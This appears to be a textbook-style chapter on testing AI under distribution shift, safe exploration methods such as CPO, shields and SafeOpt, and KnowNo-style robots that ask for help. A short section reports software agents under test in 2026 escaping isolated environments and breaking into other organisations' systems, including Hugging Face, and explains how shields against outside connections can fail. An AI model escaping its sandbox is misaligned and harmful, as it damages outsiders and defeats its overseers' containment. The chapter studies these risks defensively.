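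Unfamiliar inputs do not always make a model less accurate. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies models for tables of data, which tend to give the same answer to every input that is very different from their training data. For a group in which few people have high incomes, always answering "low income" can be more accurate than the model's usual predictions. For forests at an unusual altitude, the constant answer was mostly wrong. When a detector flags an input as unfamiliar, that is a reason to check the system's answer, but the detector's score alone does not show that the answer is bad.

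A system can use these signals to decide when to decline to answer. Suppose the robot acts alone when its confidence is at least 90% and otherwise asks a person. According to the table, it makes 3 mistakes on its own in the office and 18 in the factory. It asks for help 40 times in both places, so the owner can't tell from the number of questions that it is making more mistakes in the factory. Conformal prediction, which uses confidence scores to choose a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, also needs calibration examples that resemble the inputs in use.

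All these measures can degrade under the same shift that causes the mistakes. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, knew of no rigorous, large-scale comparison of the many existing methods for estimating uncertainty on shifted data. They built a benchmark that measures how shift affects both accuracy and calibration. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that calibration error rose greatly on two shifted image sets. Such testing is still far from routine. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites a survey of 19 uncertainty methods for language models in which robustness to shift featured in only ten.

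Estimating a system's accuracy in a new building from its own outputs would avoid the need to label new photographs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that such estimates become less reliable under shift, because the model's predictions are biased there, and proposes adding evidence from a second, more general model. In *ODP-Bench*, agreement between several models still ranked them well on the two image sets where calibration was poor, but even the best-ranked model may not be good enough for the owner's purpose.

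Language-model agents can express doubts, but they may not do so. Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash across 13 tasks. Each time, the model had completed the original version of the task and then failed an altered one. In 27 of the runs, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt, and in one, it stated a problem and gave up without asking the user. It never suspected that anyone had altered its input. In 13 runs, the first visible mistake was accepting a corrupted value and carrying it forward. The records cover only one model and only its failures, so they don't show how often doubt helps an agent recover.

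### Choosing which shifts to test

The seven changes in LIBERO-Plus produce too many combinations to test. If each change is either absent or present at one of three levels of severity, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, and running each 200 times would take more than three million runs. Testing the changes only in pairs, at every combination of severity levels, reduces the number of combinations to 189, but still omits any change that LIBERO-Plus doesn't include.

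A sensible list starts from the developer's statement of where and how people will use the system. For the robot, an evaluator could check how its cameras, instructions, sensors and tools will differ from those in the training data. Incident reports and complaints may suggest differences the developer had not considered. Testing the robot in a factory matters little if it is meant only for offices, unless owners are likely to ignore that restriction.

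Evaluators should then prioritize shifts by how often they occur and how much harm they could cause. Dim light may affect a third of a cleaning robot's jobs and make it miss some dirt, while a wet floor near an open socket may occur once in a thousand jobs and kill someone. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most failures of AI agents as benign and a few as catastrophic. An average over common shifts would not reveal the danger near the socket, so rare and dangerous cases need their own tests, with a pass mark that the evaluator sets before seeing the results. An evaluator can also make almost any system look robust by adding many easy shifts, and the same work warns that the choice of tasks and their mix of difficulty can change which agent looks better.

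As with other test questions, the evaluator should keep some of the alterations secret. The LIBERO-Plus experiment with moved cameras shows how much training on known alterations can raise a score. The evaluator could publish the types of change but keep particular rooms, wordings and combinations private, and add a few types that the developer has not seen. With access to the training data, the evaluator can also check that it doesn't contain the supposedly unfamiliar cases.

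No list of test conditions written before release will stay complete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares testing a general-purpose model under shift to monitoring a system that keeps changing, since the model's inputs in use are not fixed. The robot's owner might buy new lamps or start giving instructions in another language. The evaluator's report should therefore list the conditions it covered, so that the owner can tell when the robot is operating outside them. If the robot records the rooms where it asked for help or where a person corrected it, the evaluator can add those rooms to the next test.

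## Limiting harm while a system learns by trial and error

Safe exploration is a problem for any robot that keeps learning in a new building. A cleaning robot, for example, has to try pressing harder with its mop to discover that old coffee stains need more pressure, but pressing too hard on soft wood leaves a permanent scratch.

Some researchers have called an agent safe if it can always return to where it was, so that every mistake is reversible. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) object that this rule also forbids good actions that are irreversible, such as a cleaning robot throwing something away. They propose stating separately what the agent should achieve and what harm it must avoid.

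### A limit on expected harm

In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent receives a cost, separate from its reward, whenever it does something harmful, and the developer sets a limit on that cost:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_r(π) is the total reward it is expected to earn in an episode (one complete run of the task), J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. Many versions give less weight to later rewards and costs. A robot can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

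The obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the system's reward each time it does something harmful, but the right penalty is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower zone. The robot largely ignored the boundary when the penalty was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5. A developer can decide that a robot may bump into furniture at most once per job, but can't know beforehand which penalty will produce that result.

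A constraint covers only the harms that somebody has defined as costs, so developers can forget to include a harm, such as breaking a vase, just as they can when writing a reward. Ray and colleagues respond to the objection that constraints merely shift the problem from rewards to costs. They reply that developers can learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards, and they suspect that costs carry over to new tasks better than rewards do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whether a robot is mopping or building furniture.

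### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. Suppose the cleaning robot can mop in two ways, and its limit is one bump per job.

| Way of mopping | Reward per job | Bumps per job |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 3 |
| Careful | 6 | 0.5 |

The robot chooses the way with the higher score, where λ is the current penalty:

score = reward − λ × (bumps − 1)

After each round of jobs, the training program adds 0.25 × (bumps − 1) to λ, but never lets it fall below zero. Starting from λ = 0, the robot mops fast for four rounds, and λ rises by 0.5 each time. At λ = 2, careful mopping scores 7 and fast mopping scores 6, so the robot switches. λ then falls slowly until fast mopping scores higher again for one round. From then on, the robot mops carefully in four rounds out of five and averages exactly one bump per job.

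The robot meets its limit on average, but it bumped into things three times as often as allowed in each of the first four rounds, and it still does so in every fifth round. Practical methods change the policy more gradually, but Achiam and colleagues point out that they have the same weakness. In theory, the policy is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only after training has converged.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

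Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep costs near the limit throughout training. Each update has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate how small changes to it would affect reward and cost.
2. Among policies close to the current one, choose the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit.
3. If no nearby policy meets the limit, ignore the reward and make the change that reduces cost fastest.

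Staying close matters because the predictions come from the old policy's experience and become less reliable as the new policy differs more. If the calculation in step 2 is exact, the new policy's cost has an upper bound:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the allowed change, and γ is the discount, a number below 1 that gives each later step less weight. The last term, ε, is the most that the new policy's next action would change the expected cost in any situation.

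This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the extra term is 140, so a robot with a cost limit of 25 could reach 165 without breaking the guarantee. The program also has to approximate the calculation, which can add errors. In the 2017 experiments, CPO still kept costs close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray et al., 2019) is a set of simulated tasks for measuring whether agents respect safety constraints while they train. Its three robots move to a goal, press buttons or push a box. The 18 tasks with constraints contain hazards such as fragile vases, moving objects and forbidden areas, and the layout changes in every episode. A robot may have unsafe interactions in an average of at most 25 steps per 1,000-step episode.

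The table compares three constrained methods with PPO, a common training method that ignored the costs. Each figure is an average over the 18 tasks, with PPO's result set to 1.

| Method | Reward at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
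| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO broke the limit on nearly all tasks, while the Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within it, which contradicts the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their tasks are harder than earlier ones. They also left out an addition from 2017 that predicted unsafe states. An evaluator therefore shouldn't accept a method's theoretical guarantee as evidence about a particular robot.

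The Lagrangian methods were safer but gave up about two thirds or more of the reward. With the four-legged robot, they earned almost none, so few safety violations may mean only that a robot has learned to do very little. The methods also still caused harm during training. Ray and colleagues explain that standard methods that learn only from fresh experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them.

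### Newer results from CRAX

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven constrained methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. No method was best throughout. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty finished within the limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O had the highest safe reward in eight, but exceeded the limit in seven.

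The group also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the limit during training. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to run without speeding, all four finished within the limit, but three had exceeded it earlier, which a table of final results would not show. P3O's average excess over the whole run was larger than the limit. The fourth method, FOCOPS, never exceeded the limit, but it barely learned to run.

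Most of these robots received direct readings of their own position and nearby hazards. When Tomilin and colleagues gave them camera images instead, none of the methods tested learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, rewards fell and the limit on unsafe behavior became harder to meet. The office robot relies on a camera, so good results from simulated robots with perfect hazard sensors are weak evidence of how it will perform.

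Repeating training runs also makes results more reliable. The group's margin of error was about 40% of the average result with three runs per method and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the results look more certain than they were. Safety Gym's published results are based on three runs per task, so small differences in them mean little.

### How an average hides a fire

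Two systems can meet the same limit on expected cost while posing very different dangers. Suppose one robot breaks a cup, with a cost of 1, in 1% of episodes, and another starts a fire, with a cost of 100, in 0.01% of episodes. Both have an expected cost of 0.01 per episode, but over 100,000 episodes the first breaks about 1,000 cups and the second starts about ten fires.

Developers can limit something other than the overall average. One option is conditional value at risk, the average cost in a chosen share of the worst episodes, which *TRC* (2023) combines with small policy updates like those in CPO. Another is a limit on the probability that cost exceeds a chosen amount. Whether either helps depends on the numbers the developer chooses:

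| Measure | Robot that breaks cups | Robot that starts fires |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, all episodes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average cost, worst 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost, worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| Average cost, worst 0.01% | 1 | 100 |
| Probability of any cost | 1% | 0.01% |

Measuring cost over the worst 1% of episodes does not distinguish between the robots, and a limit on the probability of any cost would favour the one that starts fires. Giving fire its own cost and a much stricter limit can affect training only if fires are recorded or predicted, and there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 episodes will contain no fire. For rare disasters, it is safer to restrict what the robot may do at each step.

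### SafeOpt's expanding safe set

SafeOpt chooses settings for a robot, such as its driving speed, and tries only those that it can predict to be safe. The original algorithm required performance to stay above a minimum. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to several separate safety requirements and tested it on a small flying robot. It works as follows:

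1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe, even if it performs badly.
2. Run the robot with that setting and measure performance and safety.
3. Use a statistical model called a Gaussian process to predict the results of untested settings, with a range of uncertainty around each prediction.
4. Add a setting to the safe set only if the pessimistic end of its range is still safe.
5. From the safe set, pick out the settings that might be the best and those that could help expand the set. Try the one with the most uncertain result, then return to step 3.

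*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes the selection rule in step 5. If the assumptions hold, SafeOpt has a high probability of avoiding every unsafe setting across all trials, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on average cost. But it may never reach the best setting if doing so requires trying unsafe ones.

The safety guarantee depends on both the safe start and the assumptions behind the uncertainty ranges. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced the ranges required by the theory with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations. This removes the guarantee, and they showed in simulations that it can lead to unsafe trials. A correct range requires a limit on a mathematical measure of the unknown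 function's complexity, and they know of no way to get that limit from ordinary engineering knowledge.

Their alternative assumes limits on how fast safety can change with a setting and on how large measurement errors can be, both of which an engineer can check more easily. Suppose the cleaning robot drives towards a wall at 0.2 metres per second and stops at least 30 centimetres away, after allowing for measurement error. If each extra 0.1 metres per second reduces the gap by at most 10 centimetres, every speed below 0.5 metres per second is safe to try. If a wet floor makes each increase reduce the gap by 20 centimetres instead, the robot hits the wall at any speed above 0.35.

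SafeOpt is better suited to tuning a handful of settings than the millions of weights in a neural network. Most versions check a grid of possible combinations, which grows quickly as settings are added. With ten values per setting, two settings give 100 combinations and eight give 100 million.

### Shields and barrier functions

A shield is a program between the agent and its motors that blocks any action that would break a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate shields automatically from such rules and a simplified model of the environment. A rule might be that a cleaning robot's wet mop must never come within 20 centimetres of a socket. The shield has to act before the mop reaches that distance, because a moving robot needs room to brake. The shield must also leave the robot a safe action to take.

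The shield does not depend on how the agent learns, so an evaluator can test it separately, even if nobody understands the policy. In the 2017 experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned better. The main drawback is that somebody must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. If the model omits a socket behind a desk, the shield will not stop the mop from touching it.

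A control barrier function gives each state a number h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when it is unsafe. A controller then restricts how quickly the robot may approach the boundary:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

The constant α lies between 0 and 1. Let h be the mop's distance from the socket minus 20 centimetres, and α be 0.3. When h is 50 centimetres, the next step may reduce it to no less than 35 centimetres, and the step after that to no less than 24.5. The robot can keep approaching the 20-centimetre boundary but never cross it. If the agent proposes a larger step, the controller replaces it with the closest permitted one. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a 2019 method by Cheng and colleagues that builds such functions into reinforcement learning for continuous control.

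The controller needs a model that predicts where each action will take the robot. At h = 10, the controller permits a move of 3 centimetres. If the wheels slip and the robot slides another 8 centimetres, h falls to −1. Engineers can leave room for such errors only if they know roughly how large they may be. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that methods for keeping a robot within a safe set of states need both a model and a description of its uncertainty beforehand.

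| Method | What it needs to know | How a mistake can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | Which events count as harm, and how costly they are | Nobody assigned a cost to spilled bleach |
| SafeOpt | A safe starting point and how fast safety can change | The robot brakes worse on wet floors |
| Shield | Which actions are unsafe in each situation | The map omits a socket |
| Barrier function | Where each action will take the robot | The wheels slip |

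A mathematical proof of safety applies only while its assumptions hold, so an evaluator should test them, for example by moving a socket, wetting the floor or adding errors to the sensors. A developer can combine methods, using a shield to block dangerous actions near electrical sockets and a limit on the average amount of scuffing to furniture.

### From a simulator to a real building

Developers avoid most of the danger by letting a robot make its early mistakes in a simulator, where they hurt nobody. A fast simulator can also run far more trials than developers could run in a real office. Tomilin and colleagues reached peak simulation speeds 25 to 180 times those of a widely used successor to Safety Gym on the same hardware. Some policies trained in simulators also work on physical robots.

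Ray and colleagues expected simulators to be least adequate where AI systems interact with people or very complex systems. A robot trained around simulated office workers who always step aside may be unprepared for a real one who trips over it or tries to pick it up. Training also can't discourage harm that the simulator doesn't represent. If simulated water never runs into sockets, training gives the robot no incentive to avoid puddles near them.

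Safety Gym shows how much a simulator can simplify. Its forbidden areas are circles on the floor with no physical effect, and separate sensors detect each kind of object. A robot trained there learns to avoid hazards that the software has already identified, whereas the office robot must first recognise a socket in a camera image.

A change of task or safety rules after simulation can also undo what a robot has learned. Ray and colleagues warn that an agent may forget its constraints while learning a new task, even if the constraints haven't changed. Starting from a policy trained without constraints can be worse. In a simulated robot arm task, Tomilin and colleagues further trained such a policy with four constrained methods, and three exceeded the limit.

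Before relying on simulator results, an evaluator could compare predicted and actual braking distances on several floors, at low speed and with a person ready to stop the robot. The evaluator should also ask whether the robot will continue to learn after delivery. If so, it will explore in every owner's building, and a test of the delivered policy doesn't cover what the robot may try next.

### When software agents reach the outside world

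For a software agent, the equivalent of a simulator is an isolated set of computers, which protects outsiders only if the agent can't get out. In several cases in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, agents under training or test reached other organisations' real systems.

The failure was partly an exploration problem, because the agents did harm in an environment where their developers expected mistakes to have no outside consequences. During reinforcement learning, an agent may also find a way out of such an environment by trial and error, and a grader that rewards the result will reinforce that behavior.

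The word "exploration" fits agents under test less well, because their weights are usually fixed and so they learn nothing lasting from what they try. Breaking into another organisation's computers also takes a series of steps that build on each other, which looks more like skilled pursuit of a goal than a robot experimenting with a mop. Making an agent experiment less would reduce accidental discoveries, but would not stop an agent that already knows how to break in.

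Limits on average harm are also a poor fit, because no rate of break-ins is acceptable. A shield that blocks outside connections is more suitable and works whether or not the agent is learning. But it relies on a complete list of routes out of the test environment, and an agent can escape through a route missing from the list, just as the mop can touch an unmapped socket.

### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

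Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that the usual account of safe exploration leaves out the people and organisations around a system. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

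Raji and Dobbe's other example is a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The car did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but relied on it too much, and the system's checks on his attention were ineffective. Raji and Dobbe consider both cars to have been in public testing, where companies should expect software to fail, so they put more weight on the missing safeguards than on the software errors. They also want the people whom a system may affect to have a say in its safety requirements, instead of leaving these to a small group of developers.

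One reply is that better software would have prevented both crashes, however inattentive the drivers were, because a shield can't be distracted by a phone. The Tesla case also doesn't fit the usual meaning of "exploration", since the customer was using a product rather than helping it try unfamiliar actions. A narrower definition of exploration lets researchers compare methods and find, for example, that CPO breaks its limits on harder tasks.

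But every method above depends on human decisions, such as what counts as a cost or when a map is good enough. A person who can stop the robot is a safeguard only if they are watching. An evaluator who checks the shield should also find out who supervises the trials, how often they have intervened and whether anyone reviews their work. Cleaners and office workers may know of dangers that the office robot's developer never considered.

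### What an evaluator should record

The developer has to start keeping the training logs that this check needs before the first trial. They should include the following:

| Record | Example for the cleaning robot |
|---|---|
| Every violation, with its time and severity | Touched a socket with a wet mop in episode 412 |
| The worst episode | Flooded a room and damaged the floor below |
| Near misses, by a definition fixed in advance | Stopped with the mop 2 centimetres outside the forbidden zone |
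| Blocked actions | The shield prevented 30 moves towards sockets |
| Recoveries | Backed away from a spill without help |
| Human interventions | A supervisor pressed the stop button |
| Work completed | Cleaned 80% of the rooms |

The number of blocked actions shows whether the policy itself is becoming safer. If the shield still blocks as many moves after a month, the robot has not learned to avoid sockets and will be dangerous whenever the shield fails. Measuring how much work the robot completes keeps evaluators from praising one that avoids harm by standing still.

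Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost per step over all of training, including the agent's exploratory actions. This is better than testing only the final policy, but they acknowledge that it hides large swings in cost. Suppose two robots each train for 1,000 episodes with a cost limit of 25 per episode. One has a cost of 20 in every episode. The other has a cost of zero in 900 episodes and 200 in the remaining 100. Both average 20, but the second exceeds the limit by 175 in a tenth of its episodes.

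Tomilin and colleagues measure such excesses by adding up only the cost above the limit. But they calculate this total from periodic evaluations of the policy, so it can miss harm the agent causes while experimenting between evaluations. An evaluator should apply the same calculation to every training episode and report the total number of serious violations next to any average, because a longer training run can lower the average cost per step even as the number of injuries rises.

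## Robots that are unsure of their next step

After training, a robot with a good policy and a working shield can still be unsure what to do. Suppose someone tells the cleaning robot to "clean up over there" when there are wet patches by the wall and by the window. The robot can act on its best guess, gather more information, ask a person or stop.

The best choice depends on the cost of a mistake as well as its probability. Asking is worthwhile if:

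chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

Suppose a robot's question takes two minutes of somebody's time, and the robot has a 5% chance of being wrong if it guesses. If a mistake means ten minutes of extra cleaning, the expected loss from guessing is half a minute, so the robot should act without asking. If a mistake ruins a floor that takes 1,000 minutes to repair, the expected loss is 50 minutes, so the robot should ask.

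Gathering information can have fewer drawbacks than either option. The robot could turn its camera to look for a socket behind the desk, or test its brush on a hidden corner of the floor. But it must do this without causing harm, so it should not drive through a puddle to get a better view.

Stopping is often the safest choice, but a robot that stops in a fire exit blocks it, and one that stops while filling a bucket may flood the room. A car should not stop on a level crossing, nor a surgical robot halfway through a cut. Developers therefore have to define a safe way to stop, such as turning off the tap, lifting the mop and leaving the doorway before waiting. The robot needs the same routine when it asks a question, because the answer may take ten minutes or never come.

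### KnowNo, step by step

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a person. It uses conformal prediction to choose which options the robot should keep. If the developer accepts errors in 15% of scenes, the preparation goes as follows:

1. Collect 400 calibration scenes, each with an instruction, that resemble those the robot will meet.
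2. In each scene, have the language model propose four different next steps. Add a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and put the five in random order under the letters A to E.
3. Have a person mark the right option.
4. Ask the model which letter is right, and record the probability it gives each letter. This is its confidence in that option.
5. Give each scene a score of 1 minus the confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer.
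6. Sort the scores. The threshold is the score at position (400 + 1) × (1 − 0.15) = 340.85, rounded up to 341.

Suppose the 341st smallest score is 0.72. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks.

| Next step | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Mop along the wall | 0.47 | Yes |
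| Mop by the window | 0.41 | Yes |
| Sweep under the desk | 0.06 | No |
| Empty the bin | 0.04 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks whether to mop by the wall or by the window. A robot that always chose its highest-scoring option would have started mopping by the wall without asking.

The 341st score works as the threshold because the score of a new scene from the same source as the 400 is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the robot keeps the right option. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A worse model gives the right options less confidence, which raises the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions.

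The method uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. In simulated tests with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", KnowNo asked for help in 79% of cases. When Ren and colleagues used the probabilities of whole sentences instead, the robot asked every time.

Tasks with several steps need a stricter threshold. If a robot had an independent 85% chance of choosing correctly at each of five steps, it would get all five right only 44% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore score each calibration task by its worst step, so that the 85% applies to whole tasks. If the model's confidence in the right action was 0.90, 0.60 and 0.35 over three steps, the task's score is 1 − 0.35, or 0.65.

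### Results on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They set targets of 75% for sorting and 85% for the kitchen. The simpler method in the table adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a chosen level. The group tuned this method to choose the right plan about as often as KnowNo.

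| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate in sorting, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than the simpler method. The kitchen robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. KnowNo covers the choice of a step and assumes that the robot can carry it out, so the 85% figure does not describe the share of tasks the robot will finish.

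The robots also asked a lot of questions. The sorting robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials. If the cleaning robot took 200 steps a day and asked at 58% of them, somebody would have to answer 116 questions a day. The test instructions were often deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary office would probably ask fewer questions.

These experiments used a 2023 language model, PaLM 2, and a newer one may need less help. GPT-3.5, which the group tested on the kitchen tasks without a physical robot, still chose the right plan 87% of the time but needed help in 86% of cases. It tended to favour the letters D and E, regardless of which options they stood for.

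### What the 85% guarantee means

The guarantee requires that new scenes come from the same distribution as the calibration scenes and that the person always answers correctly. If both conditions hold, then with 99% probability over the choice of calibration scenes, the robot will choose correctly, with the person's help, in at least 85% of new scenes.

The 99% is there because the 400 calibration scenes might be unusually easy. With the 341st smallest score as the threshold, about one calibration set in 100 would give a success rate of roughly 81% or less. To guard against this, Ren and colleagues calibrate for a lower error rate than the one they promise. With 400 scenes and a promised success rate of 85%, the robot would have to use about the 357th smallest score, so it would ask for help more often than in the example above.

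The 85% is also an average over all scenes. A robot that chooses correctly in 92% of ordinary scenes and 22% of scenes near sockets meets the target if one scene in ten is near a socket. The method counts fetching the wrong drink and putting a wet mop in a socket as one error each. A developer could instead calibrate separately on dangerous scenes, with a much smaller error allowance.

Not all of the remaining 15% of cases lead to accidents. If the robot offers a person two wrong options, the person can reject both and halt the robot. A single wrong option is more dangerous, because the robot carries it out without asking.

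### New buildings and missing options

If the robot moves from offices to hospitals, the scenes no longer match the calibration set, so the 85% guarantee doesn't apply. The robot's success rate can still fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new scenes, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. If that distance is 0.10, the guarantee drops from 85% to 75%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies this kind of limit to robots and points out that only changes affecting the robot's errors matter. Starting farther from an obstacle, for example, may make no difference.

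Nobody knows in advance how different a new building will be, and a large difference makes the limit useless. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports that a language model calibrated on school mathematics stayed above its theoretical minimum on much harder science questions. This is only mildly reassuring, because the minimum falls as the test questions become less like the calibration questions.

A distribution shift can also make a system too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), which predicts the costs of running AI agents, calibrated a threshold on short conversations and used it on long ones. The threshold covered 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%. A robot with this problem would ask many needless questions. Adjusting the threshold after each result brought coverage back to 90.0%. A robot could make the same adjustment only if someone told it whether its choices were right, including those it made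 without asking.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input. On a set of exam questions, this method's coverage was closer to the intended level than the standard method's. It would help the robot in a hospital only if some of the calibration scenes looked like hospitals.

KnowNo can also fail when the language model doesn't propose the right step. Suppose a coffee machine is leaking and the robot should alert someone to turn off the water, but the model proposes four ways to mop. The right answer is "an option not listed here". If the model gives this option a score of at least 0.28, the robot keeps it, and a person can name the missing step. If the model instead gives 0.90 to "mop by the window", the robot mops without alerting anyone.

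The calibration scenes may include a few such cases, and KnowNo's 15% includes them, but they may be more common in a new building. The robot's software also has to describe the scene correctly. If the description omits the leak, the model has no evidence that an option is missing. An evaluator can test this by hiding objects from the camera. An evaluator should also check that the robot asks when "an option not listed here" is the only option left, since it then has no action to carry out.

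### Fewer and better questions

Most later work on KnowNo aims to reduce how many questions the robot asks. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) gives the language model a library of past instructions with explanations of which steps were valid and why. For each new instruction, the model reads the three most similar examples before it rates its options. The paper reports fewer unnecessary questions at the same guaranteed success rate.

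Liang and colleagues also point out that a robot can ask the wrong question. If someone requests a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite or an apple, this counts as a success under KnowNo because the right drink is on the list. Offering the apple is harmless, but a robot that offers to heat food in a plastic or metal bowl is suggesting something dangerous, and a person in a hurry might choose the metal one.

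*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes the language model itself. It adds a training penalty when the model keeps the right option but also keeps a rival. If the right option has a confidence of 0.47, the strongest rival has 0.41 and the cutoff is 0.28, the penalty is about 0.41 − 0.28 = 0.13. The penalty disappears once the rival falls below 0.28. In the paper's robot planning tests, this method led to fewer requests for help than ordinary fine-tuning did. The developer must recalibrate afterwards, because training changes the confidence scores.

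*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that another method, LAP, also considers whether the robot can physically carry out each option, which again reduces the number of questions it asks. This addresses part of the gap between plans and finished tasks in the kitchen, since a robot should not choose a step its arm can't perform.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

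A fixed error allowance is unsuitable when one mistake can kill someone. Even a robot with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. Trial and error can't solve this, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that has tried neither cannot tell which is which.

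The agent therefore needs an outside source of information, such as a mentor who can show it what to do. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), showed that a mentor alone is not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. The safe action may differ from region to region, so the agent can't use an answer from one region to work out what is safe in another. If it asks too rarely, it has to guess in most regions, and the small risks from those guesses add up.

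The result is more hopeful if the mentor follows a policy that the agent could learn. The algorithm works roughly like this:

1. Keep a set of candidate policies and favour those that have agreed with the mentor so far. Use one to propose an action.
2. Find the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it is too different from the present one, ask the mentor and copy the answer.
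3. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
4. Also ask at random from time to time, to improve the choice of policy.

Plaut and colleagues proved that as the number of steps grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps at which it asks for help falls to zero. The 2025 paper extends this to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings, with nobody to reset them. It also shows that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, so the agent can't succeed by doing nothing.

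These proofs rest on assumptions that a real robot could easily break:

| Assumption | How the cleaning robot could break it |
|---|---|
| A mentor is always available and almost always safe | The night guard doesn't know which cables are live |
| An action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones | Two stretches of wall look alike, but only one has a socket |
| The agent can measure how similar two situations are | Its image software overlooks water on a dark floor |
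| The mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class | The mentor follows unwritten rules that no candidate policy includes |
| The agent can observe everything relevant | A colleague is asleep behind the sofa |

The similarity assumptions are especially demanding. Plaut and colleagues compare needing exact distances to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. They also say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is the number of questions it may ask the mentor. If one number is enough to describe each situation, the limit on questions over a million steps is about 32,000, ignoring constant factors. If it takes ten numbers, the limit is about 530,000, more than half of all steps. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Starting with a collection of examples would help, because the mentor would not have to cover every kind of situation.

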